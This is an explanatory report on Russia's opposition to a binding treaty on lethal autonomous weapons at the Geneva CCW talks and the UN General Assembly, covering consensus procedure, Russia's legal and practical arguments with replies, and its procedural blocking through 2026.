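# Russia's opposition to binding rules on autonomous weapons at the United Nations

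## How the Geneva talks and the General Assembly make decisions on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once someone activates them, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 states have discussed whether these weapons need new international law. Most of the discussion is in Geneva, among the parties to a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, where a single party can stop almost any decision. The United Nations General Assembly in New York also debates the subject and decides by majority vote, but its resolutions do not bind states. Because of these different rules, Russia's opposition to a binding treaty has had very different effects in the two forums.

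### What an autonomous weapon is

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that waits over a chosen area until it has a target, then attacks. An operator on the ground finds the target for some of these weapons, while automated sensors on board find it for others, according to the PIR Center's *Chapter 7. Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024). When the sensors find the target and the munition attacks without anyone's approval, it is an autonomous weapon. A remotely piloted drone may look much the same and even steer itself, but a person picks the target and decides to strike.

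The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, bases its definition on those two functions. Selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it, and attacking includes any use of force against it. This definition is broad enough to include some weapons that armies already own. States still disagree about the definition. Some want a narrower one, including Russia, which would confine the term to fully autonomous systems.

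### A framework treaty and its protocols

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Under the IHL rule of distinction, attackers must aim at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians. These rules apply to all weapons, and the CCW adds rules for particular kinds.

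The convention regulates weapons through protocols, each on one category of weapon. States adopted the first three with the convention in 1980, covering weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. They added a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on explosive remnants of war in 2003. A state can join the convention and stay out of some protocols, and many do. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, counted 125 parties to the convention but only 96 to the protocol on explosive remnants. The convention now has 128 parties.

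Under Article 8 of the convention, any party may propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if a majority agree, a negotiating conference meets, open also to states outside the convention. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots describes this procedure in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) and puts the majority at 65 parties. It counts 66 parties that have declared themselves ready to negotiate from the existing draft text on LAWS, one more than the threshold, though a declaration in a meeting is a weaker commitment than written agreement to the Secretary-General.

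The parties can also start from a Review Conference, which meets about every five years and can set a new direction for the convention. The conference sends proposals for protocols, and the subject of LAWS, to its Main Committee II, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Seven states used this route in October 2026. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their proposal, under which experts would have negotiated for 25 days in 2027 and submitted a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting.

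A majority can therefore convene a conference, but adopting a protocol there is harder. Article 8 requires the parties to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention without a vote in 1980.

### What one objection can do

Consensus in UN disarmament talks means that no state formally objects. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, Ebo and Prizeman (2026) distinguish it from unanimity because a state may dislike parts of a text, record its reservations and still let the text pass.

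CCW parties need this absence of objection at every stage. At their annual meeting, they must agree to convene the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body of CCW states that discusses LAWS, and agree on its mandate, number of meeting days and costs. For 2026 they gave the group ten days, half in March and half from 31 August, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. When the group convenes, delegations must adopt the agenda, confirm the rules of procedure and settle the organisation of work before they can discuss weapons. They then go through a draft that the chair writes and revises, and they must all accept the final report. The report goes to a Review Conference or an annual meeting, where the parties need the same agreement on the agenda and final document, and where they issue the next mandate.

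If a party objects at the start, the meeting cannot formally begin its work, though delegates can consult in the corridors or carry on informally. In November 2024 the parties held their whole annual meeting informally after Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure without limits on observers, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). Observers are organisations, such as the European Union or the Red Cross, that may attend but take no part in decisions. Two CCW meetings in November 2026 ended without an agenda over a similar demand, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026).

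Objections to wording are less dramatic, but they shape the text more. At the GGE's last session, in September 2026, the chair, Ambassador Robert van den Bos, deleted a paragraph of the draft over the choice of verb. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but supported the text anyway, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session.

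An objection to the mandate can do the most damage, because the GGE exists only as long as the parties renew it. A delegation that would be content with no talks at all has more bargaining power, since everyone else must choose between a weaker mandate and none.

### What the rules require and what practice has added

Very little of the Geneva talks' decision-making procedure is in writing. Under Rule 34 of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the conference is to "take decisions in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention". The word "consensus" does not appear in those rules. Tim Caughley, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, pointed out on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011), when the next Review Conference was about to use the same rules, that it does not appear in Article 8 either.

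The voting rule then depends on what "the same manner" means, and the events of 1980 are an odd basis for one. According to Rosert, delegates did not vote on the convention because they could not agree on how to vote. Caughley adds that the states opposed to a strict consensus rule went along only because they had few objections to the text, and that they reserved their position on the principle. In 1995 the UN's Office of Legal Affairs advised that, because delegates had not decided on a procedure in 1980, the one they used set no rule for later votes and the conference was free to choose another.

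Caughley and Rosert differ on how far that freedom goes. Caughley accepts that a new protocol needs consensus, and disputes only that lesser decisions do, such as which of two drafts to work from. Rosert goes further and proposes a two-thirds majority whenever consensus fails, relying on Rule 18, under which a majority of the participating parties forms a quorum. This is the weak point of the proposal, because a quorum sets how many parties must be present, not how many must agree. Changing the rules also takes "a decision of the Conference" under Rule 51, and how the Conference makes that decision depends again on Rule 34 and Article 8. The legal case for voting is respectable, but it is of little use until a conference president and a large number of parties are willing to act on it over open protest.

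Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argued in a 2026 article, which Løvold quotes, that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible". Issar argues that because any party can withhold its agreement, each has disproportionate leverage, which makes the system "vulnerable to strategic exploitation". The written record supports Issar most clearly on agendas, meeting days and speaking arrangements, where neither Article 8 nor the rules spell out a consensus requirement. The requirement for consensus on adopting a protocol is older and closer to the wording of Article 8.

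There are reasonable arguments for deciding by consensus. Rosert concedes that states are more likely to comply with norms they have all accepted. Ebo and Prizeman credit the practice with drawing militarily significant states into the CCW, and note that states sceptical of new rules have taken part in the LAWS talks. But these arguments do much less to justify letting a state veto the agenda than to justify seeking consensus on a treaty's contents. Ebo and Prizeman themselves suggest that states consider requiring consensus only for decisions of substance.

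### The mandates since 2014

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The PIR Center notes that the only goal stated in the mandate for these meetings was to understand the weapons better. In December 2016, the CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017 to consider options including prohibition, regulation and no action.

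In 2019 states agreed on 11 guiding principles, which are political commitments and create no legal duties. They include that IHL applies fully to LAWS and that the CCW is an appropriate forum for discussing them. Another principle, which the Russian newspaper Kommersant quotes in *Машинальный ответ* (2026), is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer it to a machine. The principles don't specify what a human must do to exercise that responsibility, and much of the later argument has been about this.

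The mandate for 2024 to 2026 was more specific. It instructed the GGE to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a binding protocol, a political declaration or something in between. This wording let states that wanted a treaty and states that rejected one work on the same draft, but it also meant that nobody could treat the result as a draft treaty. France reminded the others in September 2026 that the group had no mandate to negotiate one. The GGE adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and sent it to the Seventh Review Conference.

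That conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026 and had to write the next mandate. It started from a draft by Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired Main Committee II. The draft provided for 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028 and for a "draft protocol" at the end (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The parties settled instead on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The new task goes beyond collecting elements, but it is still undecided whether the instrument will be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

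### The two-tier approach

Much of the drafting in Geneva follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Le Poidevin described the dividing line as compliance with existing international law in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, a Reuters report of March 2026. The approach would prohibit a weapon whose effects its user cannot predict or control. A missile-defence system that fires only at incoming rockets could stay in service under conditions such as limits on where and how long it operates.

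Switzerland told the GGE in September 2026 that it would judge the final text partly by whether it kept this logic. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the same session, welcomed the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations as a valuable framework. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), published during the Review Conference, urged states to act at once to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

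The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and more than 70 ready to negotiate from the GGE's text. These figures are an uncertain measure of agreement because they come from a campaign, and because a government can want a treaty without having decided which weapons it would ban. The campaign thinks the text does too little because it doesn't ban autonomous weapons designed to attack people. Kommersant reported that Russia, the United States, Israel and several other states considered the calls for a new protocol premature and excessive.

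### The General Assembly

In New York, an objection leads to a vote. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. By Ebo and Prizeman's count, the committee adopted 63 drafts at the session that began in 2025, 49 of them after a vote, and held another 160 votes on single paragraphs. A state on the losing side can put its reasons on record in an explanation of vote, but it cannot block the resolution. The Assembly has adopted resolutions on LAWS this way since 2023.

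General Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations. A resolution can call on states to negotiate, ask the Secretary-General for a report or set up consultations, but a government that voted against it has no legal duty to follow it. Diplomats are also less inclined to treat wording adopted by a vote as "agreed language", which they can reuse without arguing over it again, than wording adopted by consensus.

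The Assembly can, however, adopt the text of a treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at the conference negotiating it. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, where three states could not block it. The Assembly adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. A treaty adopted in this way still binds only the states that choose to join it.

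## Russia's arguments against new rules, and the replies

Russia has argued its case in papers to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) since 2017, and in submissions to the UN Secretary-General in 2024 and 2025. Two foreign ministry officials repeated much of it shortly before the Review Conference of November 2026. Russia holds that existing law is enough, that new rules would come too early, and that moral objections alone cannot justify a ban. It also wants each state to decide how people control its weapons, and it expects autonomy to make attacks more accurate. Much of Russia's case depends on an unusually narrow definition of an autonomous weapon.

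### Russia's definition, tested on one weapon

In its 2024 submission, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that is intended for "combat and support missions without any involvement of the operator". Ordnance means munitions, such as shells, bombs and missiles. *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), also submitted by Russia, gave an earlier definition from the defence ministry, which excluded munitions too but included equipment under an operator's remote control.

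Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition over ten kilometres of front, set to attack armoured vehicles. It circles for up to an hour, comparing what its sensors detect with stored patterns. When it finds a match, it dives and explodes. The crew did not know at launch which vehicle it would hit, and nobody approved the strike.

Under the Red Cross definition this is an autonomous weapon, because the machine both selected the target and attacked it. Russia's definition excludes it because it is a munition, even though it is unmanned and may be fully autonomous once in the air. Russia could add that the crew's choice of area counts as involvement by the operator.

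A reusable drone that finds the vehicle on its own, drops a bomb and flies home is a harder case, since the aircraft is not ordnance. But in 2018 Russia opposed discussing drones in the LAWS talks because they are existing systems, and it still objects to any special category for "existing highly automated military systems". Its position would leave the talks to deal mostly with machines that nobody has built yet.

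Russia defended its narrow definition of LAWS in 2018 by arguing that a definition based on target identification and the command to strike would include weapons states already own. It said states would also be signaling that they want to take these functions back from machines, which can sometimes perform them better. Russia's description is accurate, but its concern only follows if states ban everything the definition covers, which they would not do under the two-tier approach.

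The definition also fits poorly with Russia's own safety advice. The 2024 submission recommends continuous monitoring by an operator who can abort the mission. A system built that way involves an operator, so on a literal reading of the definition it would not be a LAWS.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia's legal argument is that there is no need for a new treaty if states faithfully carry out their duties under international humanitarian law (IHL). Almost every state accepts the argument's premise, that IHL covers all weapons. Its duties fall on people, so a commander who launches an autonomous weapon must respect distinction, proportionality and precautions like any other commander. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires states to check that a new weapon is lawful before they field it.

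Oleg Postnikov, who heads the foreign ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, told the news agency Interfax in October 2026 that he saw "no convincing grounds" for further restrictions. His deputy, Konstantin Vorontsov, said on 16 November that the existing rules need no modernisation or adaptation, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported.

Existing law can apply to autonomous weapons without being enough to regulate them. Suppose the crew with the loitering munition checks the area at launch and finds only tanks, but a line of civilian tractors drives in forty minutes later. The rule on precautions does not specify whether one check at launch covers the whole hour, how large the area may be, or whether a person must look at the target before the strike. Two military lawyers acting in good faith could answer these questions differently, and their armies would then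 field different weapons.

Russia conceded in its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make LAWS more predictable and "thereby also promote compliance with IHL". Supporters of regulation want much the same limits, so the dispute is over whether those limits should be binding under international law.

Legal reviews are a weaker safeguard than Russia suggests. Russia noted in 2024 that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not prescribe how to conduct a review or oblige a state to publish the result. Russia takes this as a reason to leave reviews to national authorities, but the lack of these requirements also means that outsiders cannot tell whether a review was serious or took place at all. When Russia called in 2021 for more states to join the protocol, it acknowledged that the treaty does not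 bind every state.

The history of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) also weakens the argument. In 1980, states wrote protocols on mines and incendiary weapons even though general IHL already applied to them. In a statement to the annual meeting, the Russian Federation (2024) praised the convention's "high adaptivity to changing conditions of warfare", but the convention has adapted largely by adding protocols.

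### Whether it is too early

Russia has argued that new rules would be premature because autonomous weapons did not yet exist and states had not agreed on what they were. Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* quotes Russia as writing in November 2017 that "the lack of working samples of such weapons systems remains the main problem". It reasoned that states could not sensibly restrict something they did not yet understand.

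The claim was doubtful even then. A paper published the same month by the United Nations disarmament office found no technical barrier to deploying LAWS, and noted that autonomous systems were already in use in limited settings such as the open sea. Attendees at the Geneva talks told Defense One that Russian arms makers, notably Kalashnikov, were marketing weapons with autonomous targeting and firing. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, found it incongruous that Russia dismissed the weapons as non-existent while its companies seemed to be racing to build them.

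By 2026 armies had loitering munitions that find targets with their own sensors. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in September that developers in Russia, China, Japan and the United States were working on AI systems that can scout, choose targets and fire weapons. Russia's claim that no lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) exist still holds, but only under its own definition, which excludes these munitions and existing drones.

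The lack of a definition has also become a weaker reason to oppose new rules. The GGE's report of September 2026 contains a working definition, and Postnikov praised it as the first of its kind. In the same interview, he said states must agree on terms, including "artificial intelligence" itself, before they can discuss further rules for military AI. A month later, Vorontsov said that "at the moment" Russia did not share the view that the time for restrictions had come. Russia's papers of 2021, 2024 and 2025 contain no test for when it would come, and without one the argument about timing is simply an argument against rules.

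States have banned a weapon before armies used it in war, when they adopted the CCW protocol on blinding lasers in 1995. Human Rights Watch reported that year that no country was believed to have started full-scale production of these lasers or fielded them in significant numbers. It listed Russia among eight countries with reported laser weapon programmes.

Russia's 2017 paper, quoted at more length in SOFREP's *Russia derails UN effort to regulate development of ‘killer robots’*, accepted that preventive bans have precedents but called LAWS a "far more complex and wide class of weapons". The objection is fair, because an inspector can recognise a blinding laser by its purpose, whereas engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. In a later paper, Human Rights Watch granted that autonomous weapons differ from blinding lasers in many ways, but argued that their revolutionary nature makes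 an early ban more urgent.

Breadth is a better argument for a narrow rule than for no rule. However, the laser precedent also has a limit, because states got their early ban after a leading developer had changed its position. Shortly before the 1995 protocol, the US defence secretary, William Perry, reversed long-standing policy and called blinding as a method of warfare unacceptable. Russia has not changed its position on LAWS.

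### Humanity and public conscience

Many supporters of a ban find it intolerable for a machine to decide to kill a person. They often appeal to the Martens Clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed in 1899. Under the clause, people in cases not covered by a treaty rule are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

In paragraph 4 of the 2021 paper, Russia answered that these principles, and human rights, cannot be "the absolute and sole sufficient condition" for restricting a weapon. In paragraph 6 it added that attitudes to a technology may change as people gain experience of it. A ban based only on today's moral reaction may therefore rest on something temporary.

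Russia's position is defensible as a claim about existing law, since lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause can outlaw a weapon without a specific treaty. It is much less persuasive as an objection to negotiating a treaty, because states can agree to give up a weapon without first proving it unlawful, and moral revulsion is an ordinary reason to do so. Few supporters of a treaty rely on conscience alone. Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that a ban was both a moral and a legal imperative, and the Red Cross also worries about weapons whose effects users cannot predict. Since Russia rejects conscience only as an "absolute and sole" justification, supporters can easily accept its statement and still make most of their case.

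### Who decides what human control means

In 2021 Russia committed itself to keeping human control over lethal autonomous weapons systems, however advanced they become. It argues that people can control a machine without operating it directly, and that states and individuals are already legally responsible for how they use it. It concludes that each state should choose its own forms of control. Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which many other states favour, as a political term with no general relation to law.

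The 2024 submission lists ways to exercise control, including reliable design, limits on the types of target, limits on time and area, the ability to switch the weapon off, realistic testing, trained operators, and supervision of production and disposal. These measures serve very different purposes. A short time limit helps a commander foresee what the weapon will encounter. Good supervision at the factory makes the weapon work as designed, but it doesn't help the commander know who is near the target.

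If each state can choose freely from the list, with no shared minimum, it can adopt only the measures that restrict it least and still report that humans are in control. Almost any weapon could then qualify as under human control. Russia also asks that LAWS allow intervention by "a human operator or the upper-level control system", and an upper-level control system might be another machine.

Russia's complaint about vagueness has some merit. In 2018 it doubted that anyone could write criteria for how much control is "significant". A treaty that used such a word without explaining it would only postpone the dispute over its meaning. But IHL already depends on words that require judgement, such as "excessive" and "feasible", and Russia considers that law sufficient.

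In a 2025 submission on military AI in general, Russia extended its objections to the terms "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". Yet the same paper lists "increased reliability and fault tolerance" first among ways to exercise control. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, citing *The Washington Post*, reported in September 2026 that Russia and the United States had removed several such requirements from the Geneva draft, including one that a person check targets chosen by an algorithm before an attack.

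### Accuracy and civilian technology

Russia argues that autonomous weapons can aim better than human operators and avoid the mistakes people make, including those caused by fatigue, fear and anger. They would therefore hit fewer civilians by accident, and restricting them could lead to more deaths. In 2024 Russia called the greater effectiveness of these weapons "common knowledge" but offered no data. It had also said in 2018 that they were not in operation, which makes it hard to see how their effectiveness could be common knowledge.

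Russia's 2018 paper cited the advantage of smart bombs over unguided ones as an example. But a person usually chooses a guided bomb's target, so the example supports better guidance and doesn't show whether a machine should choose the target. Russia also counts an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the sources of harm, though these attitudes can lead a soldier to refuse to kill unlawfully as well as to do so.

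In *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako compares Russia's claims with its use of drones in Ukraine. Civilian casualties from short-range drones there rose by 120 per cent in 2025, to 577 killed and 3,288 injured. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that lets the operator see a live picture and abort the strike at any point before impact. Mako reports that Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians.

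Mako concludes that these systems have weakened compliance with IHL. The figures undermine the assumption that a more accurate weapon will be more lawful, because an accurate weapon hits whatever its user wants to hit. They don't show that autonomous targeting is inaccurate, because people were choosing the targets and a rise in casualties partly reflects the number of drones flying. They also pose a problem for some treaty advocates, since full control by a human operator did not protect the people below.

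Even if machines turn out to aim better than people, this is mainly an argument against a total ban, and a much weaker one against a two-tier treaty.

Russia raised its worry about civilian technology in 2017, when it wrote that military and civilian autonomous systems share the same technologies and are hard to tell apart. It was unwilling to let the talks restrict "the benefits of autonomous technologies being the future of humankind". A badly drafted treaty could restrict those benefits, but a treaty on the use of weapons need not. The laser protocol is again a useful comparison, because it bans lasers designed to blind but still allows lasers for surgery, surveying and even military rangefinding. Russia's delegation made a similar distinction in August 2019, when it told the GGE that armies use weapons systems on the battlefield, not technologies.

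### What has changed in Russia's wording

The clearest change is that Russia has stopped claiming in writing that no working samples of autonomous weapons exist. Its delegates still said so in August 2021, but its papers of 2021 and 2024 omit the claim. Russia has also hardened its position on human control. In 2017 it allowed that "meaningful human control" might be a useful concept, but it questioned the idea in 2018, dismissed it as subjective in 2019, and by 2025 was rejecting a range of related terms. The 2025 submission also extends Russia's arguments to all weapons with AI.

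Phrases such as "at the moment" are weak evidence that Russia's position is softening. Russia was already calling rules "premature" in 2021, in the same paragraph where it flatly opposed a binding instrument and a moratorium.

Russia's core arguments have barely changed. Vorontsov's statement that the law needs no modernisation or adaptation closely follows the 2021 paper. The sentence on humanity and public conscience reappears almost word for word in 2024 and 2025. Since 2018 Russia has insisted that states choose their own forms of control, and throughout it has called the CCW the right forum. The foreign ministry complained of "radically-oriented" actors in 2018, and Postnikov used similar language in 2026 when he spoke of "radically minded states".

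### What analysts think drives the position

Russia's stated reasons concern law, timing and civilian safety. Analysts have suggested other motives, mostly by inference, including military advantage. Sam Bendett, who studies the Russian armed forces, told Defense One in 2017 that the defence ministry had begun a robotics programme in 2014 to run through 2025, and had at least ten research centres looking at autonomy in warfare. He also thought the Russians were unsure how AI would work in battle and would therefore be reluctant to accept limits early. Other analysts point to Russia's long borders, the cost of soldiers and lobbying by the arms industry.

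Russia refused any ban, moratorium or regulation in 2017, more than four years before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so its opposition did not begin with the war. The war does give Russia a more immediate reason to oppose a treaty, which could now affect the development of weapons its forces rely on.

The researcher Anna Nadibaidze argued in 2022 that military interest only partly explains Russia's opposition. If Russia believed it was behind the United States and China in military AI, she reasoned, it should have welcomed some limits on its rivals. She studied Russia's written and spoken statements at CCW meetings from 2014 to March 2022 and found in them an identity as a great power, with two main elements: Russia wants a world with several centres of power, and it wants the other great powers to treat it as an equal.

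Nadibaidze's evidence is mostly the wording of Russia's statements. Russia warned repeatedly against sorting weapons into "good" and "bad" ones to suit "a particular group of States". It told the GGE in 2019 that some states could use the concept of meaningful human control to serve narrow national interests. It had complained in similar terms about the treaty on cluster munitions. Nadibaidze reads Russia's demand that each state define human control for itself as a claim to sovereignty.

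The interpretation fits the texts well but doesn't rule out a simpler one. A country that is behind its rivals may want freedom to catch up, and may doubt that they would obey a treaty. The example of cluster munitions fits both explanations, because Russia also had a military interest in keeping those weapons. Nadibaidze argues that identity shapes what Russian leaders take their interests to be, but she does not claim that it directly caused the policy.

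Postnikov's interview supports both accounts. He said that the countries seeking an immediate ban usually have no serious work of their own in the field, and called for respect for the "legitimate defence interests of all states". He also accused Western governments of promoting "responsible" military AI to lock in their lead, and demanded talks based on equality and mutual respect. But resentment over status cannot explain all opposition to new limits. The United States has no comparable complaint about being left out of the leading group, yet according to Postnikov, in remarks Interfax also reported, it "categorically rejects" any restrictions on these weapons.

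## How Russia has used consensus to limit the Geneva talks

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so Russia can block a decision in Geneva by withholding its agreement, without having to win the argument. It has done so over agendas, rules of procedure, mandates and the wording of reports. Other states also oppose binding rules, and the United States did much of the blocking in 2026, so it takes some care to tell which setbacks Russia caused.

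### Early disputes over days, reports and agendas

The parties to the CCW decide how many days the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) can meet. They gave it ten days for 2018. Late that year they disagreed over how many to allow for 2019 and settled on seven, and supporters of a treaty blamed Russia for the cut. The final reports of CCW meetings don't help much in checking this claim, because they generally record what everyone accepted and leave out who refused to accept more.

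In 2021 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) reportedly made significant progress towards a ban, but Russia and other opponents blocked it from submitting a report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. The Sixth Review Conference then failed to agree on new rules in December 2021. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* singled out opposition from Russia and the United States. The GGE got ten days of meetings for 2022, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022).

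Five days of the Geneva talks fell in March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia would not agree to the agenda, complaining that travel restrictions discriminated against its delegation. The other delegations continued informally, and the webcast was turned off at Russia's insistence, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*, a bulletin from the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will.

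Germany replied that the problem was the Russian delegation's own choice, and Switzerland said that it had no restrictions to keep Russian officials out. The United Kingdom recalled that it had not held up the Review Conference three months earlier, when COVID-19 travel rules kept its delegates away. Russia had a real difficulty, since European states had just closed their airspace to its aircraft. But it has a permanent mission in Geneva, and Russian diplomats attended the meeting and raised the objection in person.

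Russia has also used the last hours of a meeting, when everyone wants a report and time is short. At one session under Flávio Damico, the Brazilian diplomat who chaired the GGE in 2022 and 2023, it refused to allow further changes to the chair's revised text. According to Stop Killer Robots, delegates could not even correct grammatical errors. They had to choose between this text, which the campaign considered empty, and no text at all, and they accepted it at ten in the evening.

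### The expert group's report of September 2026

By 2026 the GGE had a detailed draft with growing support. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, had called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

Little in the public debate pointed to what would follow. On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised text. According to the United Nations transcript, South Korea, France and Canada could accept it as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum and warned against further deletions. Russia welcomed it as "another step in the right direction" that still needed some fine-tuning. The United States was content with the overall approach but wanted to check that the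 text stated the law accurately, which it called a technical exercise. In den Bosch agreed that the law had to be right, but added "pas trop de zèle", meaning that they should not overdo it.

Two diplomatic sources told Reuters that Russia and the United States had proposed late changes and deletions by Friday (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). That evening the chair stopped the clock, which keeps a meeting officially on its last day, and told delegates to reconvene in another room at 7.30, according to a United Nations transcript. They finished in the early hours of Saturday 5 September (Human Rights Watch, 2026), so accounts differ on the date of the meeting's report.

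*The Washington Post* later reconstructed the closed session from documents and three people familiar with it. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised the findings for China's Xinhua agency. American and Russian diplomats got requirements that the systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way removed. They also removed a passage on weighing ethics when using AI in weapons, and another that would have had a person review targets identified by an AI system before a strike. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations had. The edits went on for about 15 hours, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

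The passage on human review was probably the most important of these. The loitering munition in the earlier example finds an armoured vehicle and dives at it without anyone's approval. A rule requiring human review would have required someone to look at that vehicle first.

Some of the cuts can be defended on legal grounds. In den Bosch had acknowledged on the Thursday that some delegations did not accept certain terms in the draft as agreed terms of international humanitarian law. A state that wants the text only to restate existing law will object to them. But the report was not binding, and the GGE's job was to collect possible elements of an instrument, so it could include safeguards that the law does not yet require. The deletions were also awkward for the United States, because the Pentagon's own 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains several provisions similar to those deleted.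 In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down", but thought it still allowed the Review Conference to do more in November.

### The dispute over observers

Russia made its most disruptive demand in November 2023, when it objected to the participation of observers at the CCW's annual meeting. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*, the parties held the whole meeting informally and negotiated its outcome behind closed doors. At that meeting, they set the GGE's mandate for 2024 to 2026.

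A year later Russia set out its conditions, which Reaching Critical Will quoted in full. Each non-governmental organisation could make one informal statement, after states had finished every substantive item, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". The argument took up much of the first day, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024).

In November 2026 a similar demand kept two meetings from getting past the agenda. The parties to the protocol on explosive remnants of war met on the 12th, and the parties to the amended protocol on mines and booby traps met the next day. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia wanted to confine observers to a single slot at the end of the day. Under its proposal, the whole slot "will be stopped" if any party complains that an observer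 has been political. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a legal group that favours a treaty, but here quotes the delegates from UN transcripts.

Russia's target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. A Russian delegate accused the EU of abusing its observer status "to politicise the discussion". Russia had also argued in 2024 that the rules' chapter on observers was very vague. The complaint about the EU has some merit, because all 27 EU members are parties to the convention and can condemn the war in their own names, so an EU statement gives them an extra turn to speak.

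Russia's proposal went much further than its complaint required. Under it, Russia could have silenced the Red Cross and every campaign group in the room by objecting to one sentence from the EU. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members argued that it would "upend the powers" of the conference president. The United States and Panama also objected, and the United Kingdom said that giving observers a slot at the end of the day implied that they "have nothing to add".

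It is hard to tell whether Russia mainly wanted to silence the EU or to delay the talks on LAWS, though the delay suited Russia either way. The two protocol meetings did not deal with LAWS, which suggests that Russia's grievance against the EU was genuine.

### The Review Conference opens without an agenda

Disputes like these had already made it hard to find a president for the Review Conference. The Eastern European Group gave up its right to nominate one, and the task passed to the Non-Aligned Movement. Reaching Critical Will (2025) found this unsurprising, given that some states had blocked debate on procedural grounds at earlier meetings. The job eventually went to Julien Thöni of Switzerland, which belongs to neither group.

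Thöni opened the conference on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda at the first session over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold reported that the talks resumed off camera. By Tuesday Pakistan was telling the conference that it faced "one defining decision", and by Thursday delegates were working through the text of the new mandate in detail. Neither Løvold's account of the final days nor the news agencies' reports on the outcome give the terms on which work resumed, so it is unclear whether Russia won any of the limits it sought on observers.

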